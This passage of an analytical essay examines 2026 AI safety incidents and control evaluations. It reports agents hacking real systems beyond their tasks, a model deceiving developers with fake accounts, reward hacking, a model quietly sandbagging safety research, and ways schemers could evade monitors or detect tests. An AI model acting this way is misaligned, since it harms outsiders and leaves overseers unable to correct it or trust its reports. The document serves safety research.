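Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason longer. An agent with an impossible task and days to work on it looked for other approaches, while one with a solvable task could finish and stop.

Training had taught the models to probe for access they hadn't been given. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time there and also received a reward. OpenAI's review found that both unauthorised probing and cheating had become more common as training went on.

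OpenAI calls what happened in July an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may become more common. OpenAI says it can't easily make sure that every task is solvable when it trains on such a scale, and that it wants persistent models because hard problems require persistence.

A model can do all of this without a hidden plan. If training repeatedly rewards it for getting round obstacles, it will tend to look for ways round the next one. This explanation partly supports Bradley's optimism about patching, since developers can fix broken tasks and stop rewarding the cheats they recognise. But OpenAI recognised these cheats only after its training had rewarded them.

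### Anthropic's three incidents

The models in Anthropic's incidents had no other agents to encourage them. The company's July search of 141,006 runs found six, across three incidents, that had led to unauthorised access. Anthropic had incorrectly told each model that it had no internet access, and had not told any of them which systems were off limits.

Three models were responsible, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

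Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one, and the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but carried on. It assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to reach the company's database. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars gave the year as 2026, and never seriously reconsidered.

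The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the system as unrelated to the exercise, inferred that the system was real, and stopped.

In July this looked like progress because the newest model was the one that stopped. By September, Anthropic was less encouraged, after restarting the runs from various points to see what else the models might have done. The research model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped by luck the first time. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, going ahead with the attack much less often when the testers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

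Anthropic examined Mythos 5 most closely because the July explanation depended on what that model believed. If the model sincerely mistook the internet for a simulation, its values might still have been sound.

In the first experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 each saw one piece of the evidence the model had seen in the original run, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps. It could therefore tell real systems from simulated ones, but rarely did so when the answer would have interfered with its task.

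In the second experiment, Anthropic inserted stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the software. The model then said its target might be real in 88 per cent of repeats, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, as before. When a single line explicitly told the model that it had reached a live system on the public internet, it never used the original route, though in 22 per cent of repeats it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

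In a third experiment, the model received a reminder to leave alone any system that its task hadn't named. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder and so had more of its own activity to continue.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward whatever reading of the evidence let it keep going. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was misleading anyone or had a goal beyond the exercise. The company also regretted its July claims about what its models had believed, which it had based only on the models' own statements.

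This biased reasoning is far from scheming, but it can defeat a monitor in a similar way. Anthropic tested new chain-of-thought monitors on the incidents, and they would have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning convinced them too that everything was simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. The July agents at OpenAI at least described their misconduct as misconduct, whereas a model that has convinced itself it is doing nothing wrong leaves a much less useful record, even though it isn't trying to hide anything.

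### The UK incident and its replays

Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. Those differences also matter for judging the agents' motives. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to get online, and Anthropic's were wrong about where they were. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents unrestricted internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that nobody had told them to avoid using it. They went wrong by attacking people who had nothing to do with the task.

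AISI noticed the activity on 28 July. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, the 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs.

That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's July search. The tests were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably reflects differences in opportunity. Most of the runs Anthropic searched may never have brought a model near a real system, so the lack of incidents in those runs is only weak evidence of restraint.

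In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The Record reports that it also sent deceptive emails to real developers. This was closer to what control researchers fear than the behavior of the July agents at OpenAI, which had put little effort into deceiving people. The difference is much smaller if Mythos 5 thought it was lying to a fictional character. AISI said in August that it didn't yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

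In October, AISI tried to find out by rebuilding the test as a simulation, running Mythos 5 in it again, studying its reasoning and questioning it about what the task allowed (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). As in July, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

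Mythos 5 attacked no less often when AISI (2026) told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. If it had been attacking because it believed everything was simulated, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks, so the belief seems to have been more of an excuse than a reason.

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, the replays were simulations, so a model told that it was dealing with a real person may have rightly disbelieved it. Second, the model's answers to direct questions may differ from whatever guided it while it was working. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that the wording of a question affected the answer, and that Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm if it thought its answer would stay private (27 per cent against 13).

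The first objection is somewhat weaker because the model often wrote that real people would be hurt. For the objection to hold, the model would have to believe this only when questioned, and not while acting. The second objection is harder to dismiss, but if a model's account of its beliefs changes with its audience, those beliefs are a weak defence of its actions.

AISI's result doesn't quite match Anthropic's finding that a plain statement about the live internet stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. Timing may explain the difference, because Anthropic made the statement immediately before the decision, and its other experiment showed that the effect of a warning fades quickly. The two scenarios also differed in other ways, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

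Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible because such statements have turned out to be a poor guide to what a model will do. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

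In its assessment, Anthropic calls what Mythos 5 did "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement carries some weight because Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that its model was confused. But the judgement is about how the model pursued the exercise, and does not show whether a model could be equally dishonest about its goals.

### Worse work without saying so

In the case nearest to concealment, which involved no break-in, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research and didn't tell anyone (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026). Employees had noticed it dropping solutions that worked and making up obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the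 work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

Score-seeking can't easily explain this, because the model was giving up marks. The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. A scrupulous model might well object to some of that work, such as training other models to escape monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that the model could properly have refused in many of these cases. Astra instead behaved more like an employee who disapproves of a project, says nothing and works slowly.

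In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research by four earlier models working as coding assistants and confirmed no cases. Two of the models, both Claude models, frequently refused to do the research. The refusals were inconvenient, but a developer could see them and give the work to someone else.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what Astra was doing. These monitors were running, unlike those in the Hugging Face tests, so the incident is evidence about whether such safeguards work as well as about what models are inclined to do.

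The failure isn't surprising, because any single piece of poor work has innocent explanations. Astra failed most of the graded items in both versions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 10 and 16 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer would need roughly 490 graded items of each kind, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The developer would also need matched tasks for comparison, which it is unlikely to build unless it already suspects something.

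Astra still doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition of a schemer, because OpenAI's evidence suggests that it objected to certain work and shows no sign that it was behaving well to gain power later. But the model had a preference its developers hadn't intended, acted on it against their interests and kept quiet, which is more than any of the break-ins showed. Whatever the motive, a company that planned to use Astra to make later models safe would have received less help than it thought. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

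### From cheating to scheming

A score-seeking model has little reason to hide its cheating once it has its score. A schemer caught cheating may lose the trust it was building and the chance to use it, so it would presumably have left investigators much less evidence than the July agents did.

This difference makes conspicuous cheating, oddly, some evidence that a particular model isn't a schemer. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is one. A schemer would cheat conspicuously in the developer's tests with a probability of 5 per cent, and an ordinary model with a probability of 50 per cent. If the model cheats, the chance that it is a schemer falls to

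(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02.

If it doesn't cheat, the chance rises to about 0.32. (The numbers are invented, and a clever schemer might cheat now and then to look ordinary.)

Now suppose the developer trains against the cheating it can see, until an ordinary model also cheats only 5 per cent of the time. A clean record then leaves the estimate at 20 per cent, because both kinds of model are now equally likely to produce one. The training has made the ordinary model safer, but the developer can no longer use visible cheating to help distinguish it from a schemer.

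Something like the first half of this may have happened with Astra. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra looked much more trustworthy on that test, but it was the one that quietly did worse work on safety research. OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when OpenAI had instructed them to try.

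The comparison shows that a model can have a perfect result on a visible fault, breaking into systems to finish a task, and still have a hidden one, holding back on a task. It does not show that training taught the model to hide its bad behaviour, because these are different faults and nobody has shown that reducing one increased the other. Bradley's hope that developers will patch each form of cheating in turn depends on their noticing it first.

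The July agents attacked Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a maintainer. Nobody had asked them to, and none of them needed a secret aim. Safeguards that looked only for long-term plots would have missed these cases.

The incidents should also make scheming seem more likely only if the two have a common cause. They might, because training gave these models tendencies that their developers neither wanted nor noticed. OpenAI, for example, learned only afterwards that it had been rewarding unauthorised probing. A developer who overlooked that could also overlook a lasting aim in a model, which would be harder to see.

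The evidence against a common cause is that these faults have changed differently over time. Cheating rose during the training runs that OpenAI reviewed. Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not rise during its own training runs, that it generally declined from one production model to the next, and that more alignment training reduced it further. If measurable faults don't rise and fall together, a rise in one is a weak reason to expect a fault that nobody has yet observed. Investigators have found no lasting hidden goal in any of the break-ins, but they mostly looked for one in what the models wrote, and a scheming model would try not to reveal its goal there.

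The two kinds of model may also become harder to tell apart as tasks get longer. A model that wants a good score on a ten-minute task has reason to hide things only for those ten minutes. On a three-month project that its overseers could stop, the same model would have reason to keep them content for the full three months, and during that time it would behave much as a schemer would.

Cotra drew some comfort from how little the July agents thought about people, but they may have left people alone mainly because no one was in their way. They had concluded that a program would decide their score. In the UK test, Mythos 5 needed a person's approval to reach its goal, and it invented other people to get that approval.

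## What red-team results can show about a future adversary

Investigators still have to guess why the agents in the break-ins acted as they did. A control evaluation avoids this problem because the testers assume the model is hostile and measure whether the safeguards would stop it. The usefulness of the result depends on how well the red team imitates a hostile model, possibly one that doesn't exist yet.

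### How a control evaluation reasons

*Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen's AI-assisted survey of published work, lists three ways developers can argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe: it isn't able to, it isn't inclined to, or safeguards would stop it. A control evaluation tests the argument about safeguards.

The testers choose realistic work, such as maintaining a company's software, and decide which outcome would be unacceptable. One team sets up safeguards. The red team looks for ways to cause that outcome despite them, and usually has a model carry out the best ones. The testers then estimate how likely the outcome would be if a hostile model did the same.

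They also measure how much useful work the safeguards allow, since a company could prevent all harm by switching the agent off. In an invented example, an agent finishes 1,000 tasks a day and staff have time to check 50. On a strict setting, the monitor flags 95 per cent of the red team's attacks but also 10 per cent of honest tasks, or about 100 false alarms a day. On a looser setting, it flags 80 per cent of attacks and 3 per cent of honest tasks, or about 30 false alarms a day. The strict setting is safer only if the company finds more reviewers. OpenAI faced a similar choice with an AI tool that checks code. According to miclchen, the company let the tool miss more faults so that developers could trust its warnings, because people bypass tools that raise too many false alarms.

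If a capable red team tries hard and rarely succeeds, a model no more capable than the red team should rarely succeed either, whatever its goals. A developer can draw this conclusion without estimating the chance that the model is a schemer. But it applies only to models up to the red team's level, so the developer has to establish it again for each more capable model.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* separates evidence about control from evidence about alignment. To assess control, METR would ask whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. To assess alignment, it would examine the developer's incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse.

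### Tests of the companies' own safeguards

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitored about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding agents' traffic. In a test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to covertly sabotage the company's code. But OpenAI warned, in a passage quoted by miclchen, that the task was "unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways". The company also said that, without dedicated control evaluations, it couldn't confidently estimate how much the monitor missed in everyday use.

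OpenAI had some evidence from everyday use, because the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported on their own. This is a fair check on conspicuous misconduct, but it reveals little about misconduct that no employee would notice, which a schemer would prefer. OpenAI's later replay of the Hugging Face recordings has the same weakness, since those agents weren't hiding from a monitor.

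A test may also cover less of a system than it appears to. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A monitoring system can fail even when a component works perfectly, for instance because some agents' work never reaches that component.

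METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As part of the exercise, METR researcher David Rein worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he found agents with very broad permissions, cloud jobs that no monitor covered, and monitors that were trivially easy to get past. But the leading models of the time were "comically bad" at key parts of exploiting these weaknesses, so they couldn't yet do meaningful damage.

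According to miclchen, Anthropic's safety in early 2026 rested more on what its models couldn't do than on its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as miclchen describes it, similarly judged that AI systems in general lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. A safety argument based on what models can't do weakens with each more capable model, even if nobody makes a mistake.

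METR itself concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal version of the rogue deployment that Cotra fears. Its assessment ended in mid-March, less than four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic's August safety case also relies heavily on arguments other than control. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) rates prevention of catastrophic harm as "likely" for misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" for severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered, which is much closer to scheming. The report relies more on the claim that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have such misalignment, based on the company's experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment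 tests. Anthropic therefore expresses more confidence that the adversary control researchers worry about most is absent than that its safeguards would stop it.

The same report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that this could be wrong. Weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as "weak evidence" that the model might be harder to monitor. A red-team result from an older model would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5.1.

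There is no agreed rule for turning such findings into a verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but complains that the company collects a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. On biological risk, Mowshowitz asks what result would have crossed the threshold. A company could answer that question before running a control evaluation. If it says in advance that it will restrict a model whenever the red team succeeds more than once in 200 attempts, it will find it harder to explain away three successes.

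### How often prompt injection works

Companies publish far more figures on prompt injection than on control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around a model hold when the model itself is the attacker. In prompt injection tests, the red team imitates an outsider who plants text to try to turn the model against its user.

Recent models resist planted text much better than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely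 than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

In October, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 97.13 per cent of attacks hidden in outside material and 99.99 per cent of those addressed to it directly (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one hidden attack in 35 still worked. That rate can't be compared with Gray Swan's 2.0 per cent, because the tests used different attacks, and one measured success after 15 attempts while the other measured it per attempt.

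PromptArmor, the security firm behind several of January's disclosures, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and bases its attacks on methods seen in real cases. The firm has an interest in showing that its attacks are the strongest. But if it is right, a model with a clean record on other benchmarks still failed on a harder one.

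The results also vary with the agent's job. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's February figures that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, with no extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of using the model to browse websites.

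Repetition matters because an outsider can usually try again at little cost. Anthropic once reported an attack success rate of 1 per cent against an attacker who combined several known techniques, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

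1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and published results show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates for very strong attacks after one, ten and 100 attempts. The last column of this table shows what the rates after ten and 100 attempts would have been if each attempt independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success.

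| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate is well below the prediction at 100 attempts, probably because some situations are easy to attack and others are very hard. An attacker succeeds quickly in the easy ones and keeps failing in the rest. The simple formula therefore overestimates the danger in such cases, although it could underestimate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure. A single-attempt rate can't show which effect is larger, so developers should publish results for several numbers of attempts.

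### What a clean result bounds

A test with no failures is compatible with a failure rate above zero. Suppose a safeguard fails at random in 1 per cent of trials. The chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without failing is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

If a system failed in 1 per cent of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be just under 5 per cent. After 300 clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives about the same limit. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, so the limit on its failure rate in similar scenarios is about 2.3 per cent.

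Even a 1 per cent limit on the failure rate may be too weak for a safeguard that has to work every time. If a company's agents attempted 10,000 dangerous actions a year, a monitor with that failure rate would miss 100 of them. To show by the same method that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

The limit also applies only under the conditions of the test. All 200 coding attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, which suggests a success rate below about 1.5 per cent. But VentureBeat reported higher rates for a later model, Opus 4.8, when it was attacked in a coding environment with a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks. Single attempts succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. Either the later model was more vulnerable or the attackers had improved, and the limit calculated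 from the earlier test doesn't account for either change.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes failures occur at random, but a scheming model could choose when to fail. If it waits for a real opportunity, it will almost certainly produce 300 clean trials, and 3,000 would be no better evidence.

The main reason to make the red team attack in every trial of a control evaluation is that a model could otherwise pass by behaving well until after the test. With an attack in every trial, testers measure how often the safeguards fail, and a monitor's failures are not strategically timed.

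A schemer would also choose how to attack. Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and the monitor misses nine, an average of 3 per cent. If all nine misses were attacks of one kind, and the red team tried that kind only nine times, the monitor missed it every time. The 3 per cent figure would describe an adversary that picked at random from the 300 attempts, but a model that knew about this weakness would use only that kind of attack.

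Even a perfect score leaves this gap open. If the 300 clean trials were spread evenly over 30 kinds of attack, each kind had only ten trials. The overall rate is below about 1 per cent, but for any one kind the tester can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 26 per cent:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

A company that expects a strategic adversary should therefore concentrate its trials on the attacks that came closest to working, and report the worst result alongside the average. It also depends on the red team having thought of the right kinds of attack, because running more trials can't make up for kinds that nobody tried.

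### Red teams weaker than the future model

Future models may find attacks that today's red teams can't. The usual reply is that companies can test the safeguards against each model before giving it more access, and improve them when the red team gets through, so they don't have to prepare for every future model at once.

That plan works if capabilities grow in steps small enough for the tests to keep up. METR measures progress by an agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The review by miclchen, from early 2026, puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that pace, a year-old control evaluation covers a model with an eighth of the current time horizon. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that relevant abilities might also change suddenly as models get larger, which would leave even less time for the tests to keep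 up.

Companies can build in a margin of safety by giving the red team advantages that a real model might lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or time to study their failures. People can also join the red team. Rein could see how to exploit weaknesses that the models of early 2026 could not, which suggests what a better model might do. If safeguards hold against skilled people who know exactly how they work, companies have some reason to trust them for a generation or two of models. Anthropic's safeguards did not pass that test in the spring.

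Monitors improve too, since companies build them from the same advancing models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February summarises an experiment in which agents carried out an extra task alongside their assigned one, while another model tried to spot which agents were doing so. The relative strength of the two models affected how often the monitor was right. So a red-team result may carry over to stronger agents if the monitor improves at the same rate. But miclchen lists as an open problem whether agents improve at subtle attacks faster than monitors improve at catching them. A company may also have to use an older, weaker model as a monitor because it doesn't trust its newest one in that role.

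### Red teams that hold back

A control evaluation usually needs a model to carry out the attacks, and the most suitable one is often the model the company is worried about. A scheming model would have good reason to attack badly, because weak attacks would make the safeguards look strong and the company might then give the model more access.

A model doesn't need to be a schemer for this to happen. GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research, and attacking a company's safeguards on request is safety research. If a model held back as a red-teamer in the same proportion, with 10 successes where it could have had 16, a measured success rate of 5 per cent would correspond to a true rate of 8 per cent:

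5% × (16 ÷ 10) = 8%.

Nobody has shown that Astra holds back in this role. But by this calculation, a shortfall too small to notice in daily work could change whether a safeguard falls within a company's limit.

Testers can address the risk that a model holds back in several ways. They can train it to attack by rewarding success, which makes holding back harder to sustain. They can use another developer's model, which is less likely to share a hidden aim with the one under suspicion. They can also compare the model's attacks with those of human experts, and be suspicious if it attacks poorly despite being very good at coding. Rein's comparison at Anthropic could be grounds for such suspicion. The models may have been as bad at attacking as they looked, which seems the likelier explanation for early 2026, but the same result from a much stronger model would deserve more suspicion.

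Anthropic's monitoring looked for deliberate underperformance in Mythos 5.1's internal use and found none. According to miclchen, however, researchers have found this behavior much harder to detect than sabotage of code, so the absence of known cases is rather weak evidence that it isn't happening.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this in 58 per cent of its test scenarios, according to the review by miclchen. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Failure First, an AI safety site, cites a figure of about 29 per cent for this unstated recognition from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

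A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most when the test measures what the model is inclined to do. GLM-5, an openly available model, misbehaved much less often when it had said it might be in a test, according to a LessWrong post that miclchen cites. The results for newer Claude models in the UK institute's replays may be unreliable for the same reason. In a control evaluation, the model is told to attack, so knowing that the exercise is artificial matters little, provided the model still tries its best.

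The monitor may also do better in a test because it can recognize one. Perhaps half of the transcripts in a test contain an attack, and some of the attacks look staged, whereas a real attack in a company would be among thousands of harmless transcripts. A monitor that does well in the test may be less suspicious when it reads the company's transcripts. Testers can reduce this problem by hiding a few red-team attacks in the company's ordinary traffic without telling the staff who read the alerts, which would also test whether anyone responds.

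More realistic tests make models less likely to recognize that they're being tested. OpenAI has built evaluations from past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and models recognized these as tests much less often than invented scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and miclchen reports that models couldn't reliably distinguish the simulation from real use. But when asked, they could still tell alignment tests from ordinary tasks by what the task involved, so an unusually tempting opportunity to misbehave can reveal a test even in a realistic setting.

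Recognition is also unreliable in the other direction. GPT-5 guessed that it might be in a test in 10 per cent of ordinary conversations, and Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet. A schemer with such poor judgement would make mistakes. Suppose it attacks whenever it doesn't recognise a test, and that it recognises 58 per cent of them. The chance that it behaves well through ten independent tests is

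0.58^10 ≈ 0.004.

That would help testers a great deal, but a patient schemer could instead attack only when it was confident that the situation was real. It would pass up many real opportunities, but very few tests would expose it. A schemer that can wait might therefore need to be only fairly good at recognizing tests.

### Which prompt-injection results carry over

In tests that use planted text, the model never has a reason of its own to do harm, so no adjustment can turn the attack success rate into an estimate of how often a model would turn hostile by itself.

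Red-team tests can be informative about monitors. If a hijacked agent sends a customer list to a stranger, a monitor that reviews outgoing actions receives much the same input as if the agent had decided on its own to send it. The useful results are the share of harmful actions the monitor caught and its false alarms.

Published results rarely isolate that figure. In the coding tests on Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts by about 70 per cent. In the graphical-interface tests on Opus 4.6, they reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by only about 27 per cent. Both numbers are relevant to a schemer only if the safeguards check what the agent is about to do, rather than just scanning incoming text. Prompt-injection tests would be much more useful to people who work on control if developers reported results for the two kinds of safeguard separately.

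Failures in red-team tests are stronger evidence than successes about how a monitor would do against a future adversary. A monitor that misses theft by a hijacked agent will probably also miss theft by a scheming model, since a hijacked agent usually doesn't try to adapt to the monitor. If a monitor catches every hijacked agent, that score is best treated as an upper limit on how well it would do against a model that knew about the monitor.

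The monitor is the one place where resistance to planted text matters directly. It reads what the agent writes, so a hostile agent could include instructions to it. A company choosing a model as a monitor should want a low attack success rate in tests where the agent writes the text and the model performs the monitor's actual task. The rates that developers publish for browsing and coding don't measure this.

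## How far the published incidents should move an estimate

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, works out that an AI agent was responsible and decides to publish. Some kinds of incident are much more likely than others to be published, so the published cases are a skewed sample of what agents have done. Anyone using them to judge AI control has to allow for that.

### How cases reach the public

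Many of the published prompt injection cases are researchers' demonstrations, which prove that the weaknesses existed. We can't use them to estimate what share of products is vulnerable, because researchers who find nothing rarely publish. They also don't show how often thieves use such weaknesses, because thieves don't publish and their victims may not notice the theft.

The test incidents came to light partly by luck. Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The earliest of the three incidents it found dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, all three incidents might still be unknown.

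Even that search missed a case. SecurityWeek reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first review had left out. They showed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic had been looking for a known type of event in its own records, so outsiders looking for something less familiar would presumably miss more. Anthropic has encouraged other developers to run similar reviews. A company that has published no incidents may have found none or may not have searched.

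The record also depends on which companies report incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 24 of them in public documents, and 21 of those came from Anthropic's system cards. The simpler explanation for this share is that Anthropic publishes more detail than other companies, though its models may instead misbehave more.

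METR notes that none of the 44 cases involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence probably wouldn't be in the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

The distortion could be large. Suppose that agents misbehave openly 100 times in a year and covertly 100 times, and that people notice and publish half of the open cases but only one in 50 of the covert ones. The record would then contain 50 open cases and two covert ones. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples unless they come from a named source.)

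### Apparent scheming on X

Users of AI products often post screenshots of agents behaving badly, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues used these posts to look for scheming outside the laboratory. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words suggesting scheming or shock and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded the plainly irrelevant posts, cutting the total from 3,391,950 to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how credibly it documented scheming or related behaviour, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents.

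Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which could mean that the evidence was partial or the behaviour fairly minor. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182. On a sample of 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. That makes it about as reliable as a person, but the total still depends heavily on borderline judgements.

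No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code. Other agents did more damage. One deleted a company's live systems, including two and a half years of students' submissions. But the researchers thought incompetence might explain the more serious harms better than a hidden aim, and they found no catastrophic scheming.

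The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. More talk about scheming therefore can't easily explain the whole increase. But companies released several more capable agents during those months, and more people may have been using them. The total could have risen even if agents were no more likely to misbehave on any given task. To settle this, the researchers would need to know how many interactions went well, which they can't learn from posts on X.

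The researchers think the true number of such incidents is almost certainly higher. They searched only one platform, many professionals can't share their employers' transcripts, and less technical users may not recognise what they have seen. Users also can't report deception they didn't detect. The lack of any reported catastrophe is fairly solid evidence that none occurred, because people would probably have noticed one. It is much weaker evidence that no deployed model has a hidden long-term aim, because a model still waiting to act on one would have given its users nothing to report.

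### What outside investigators could see

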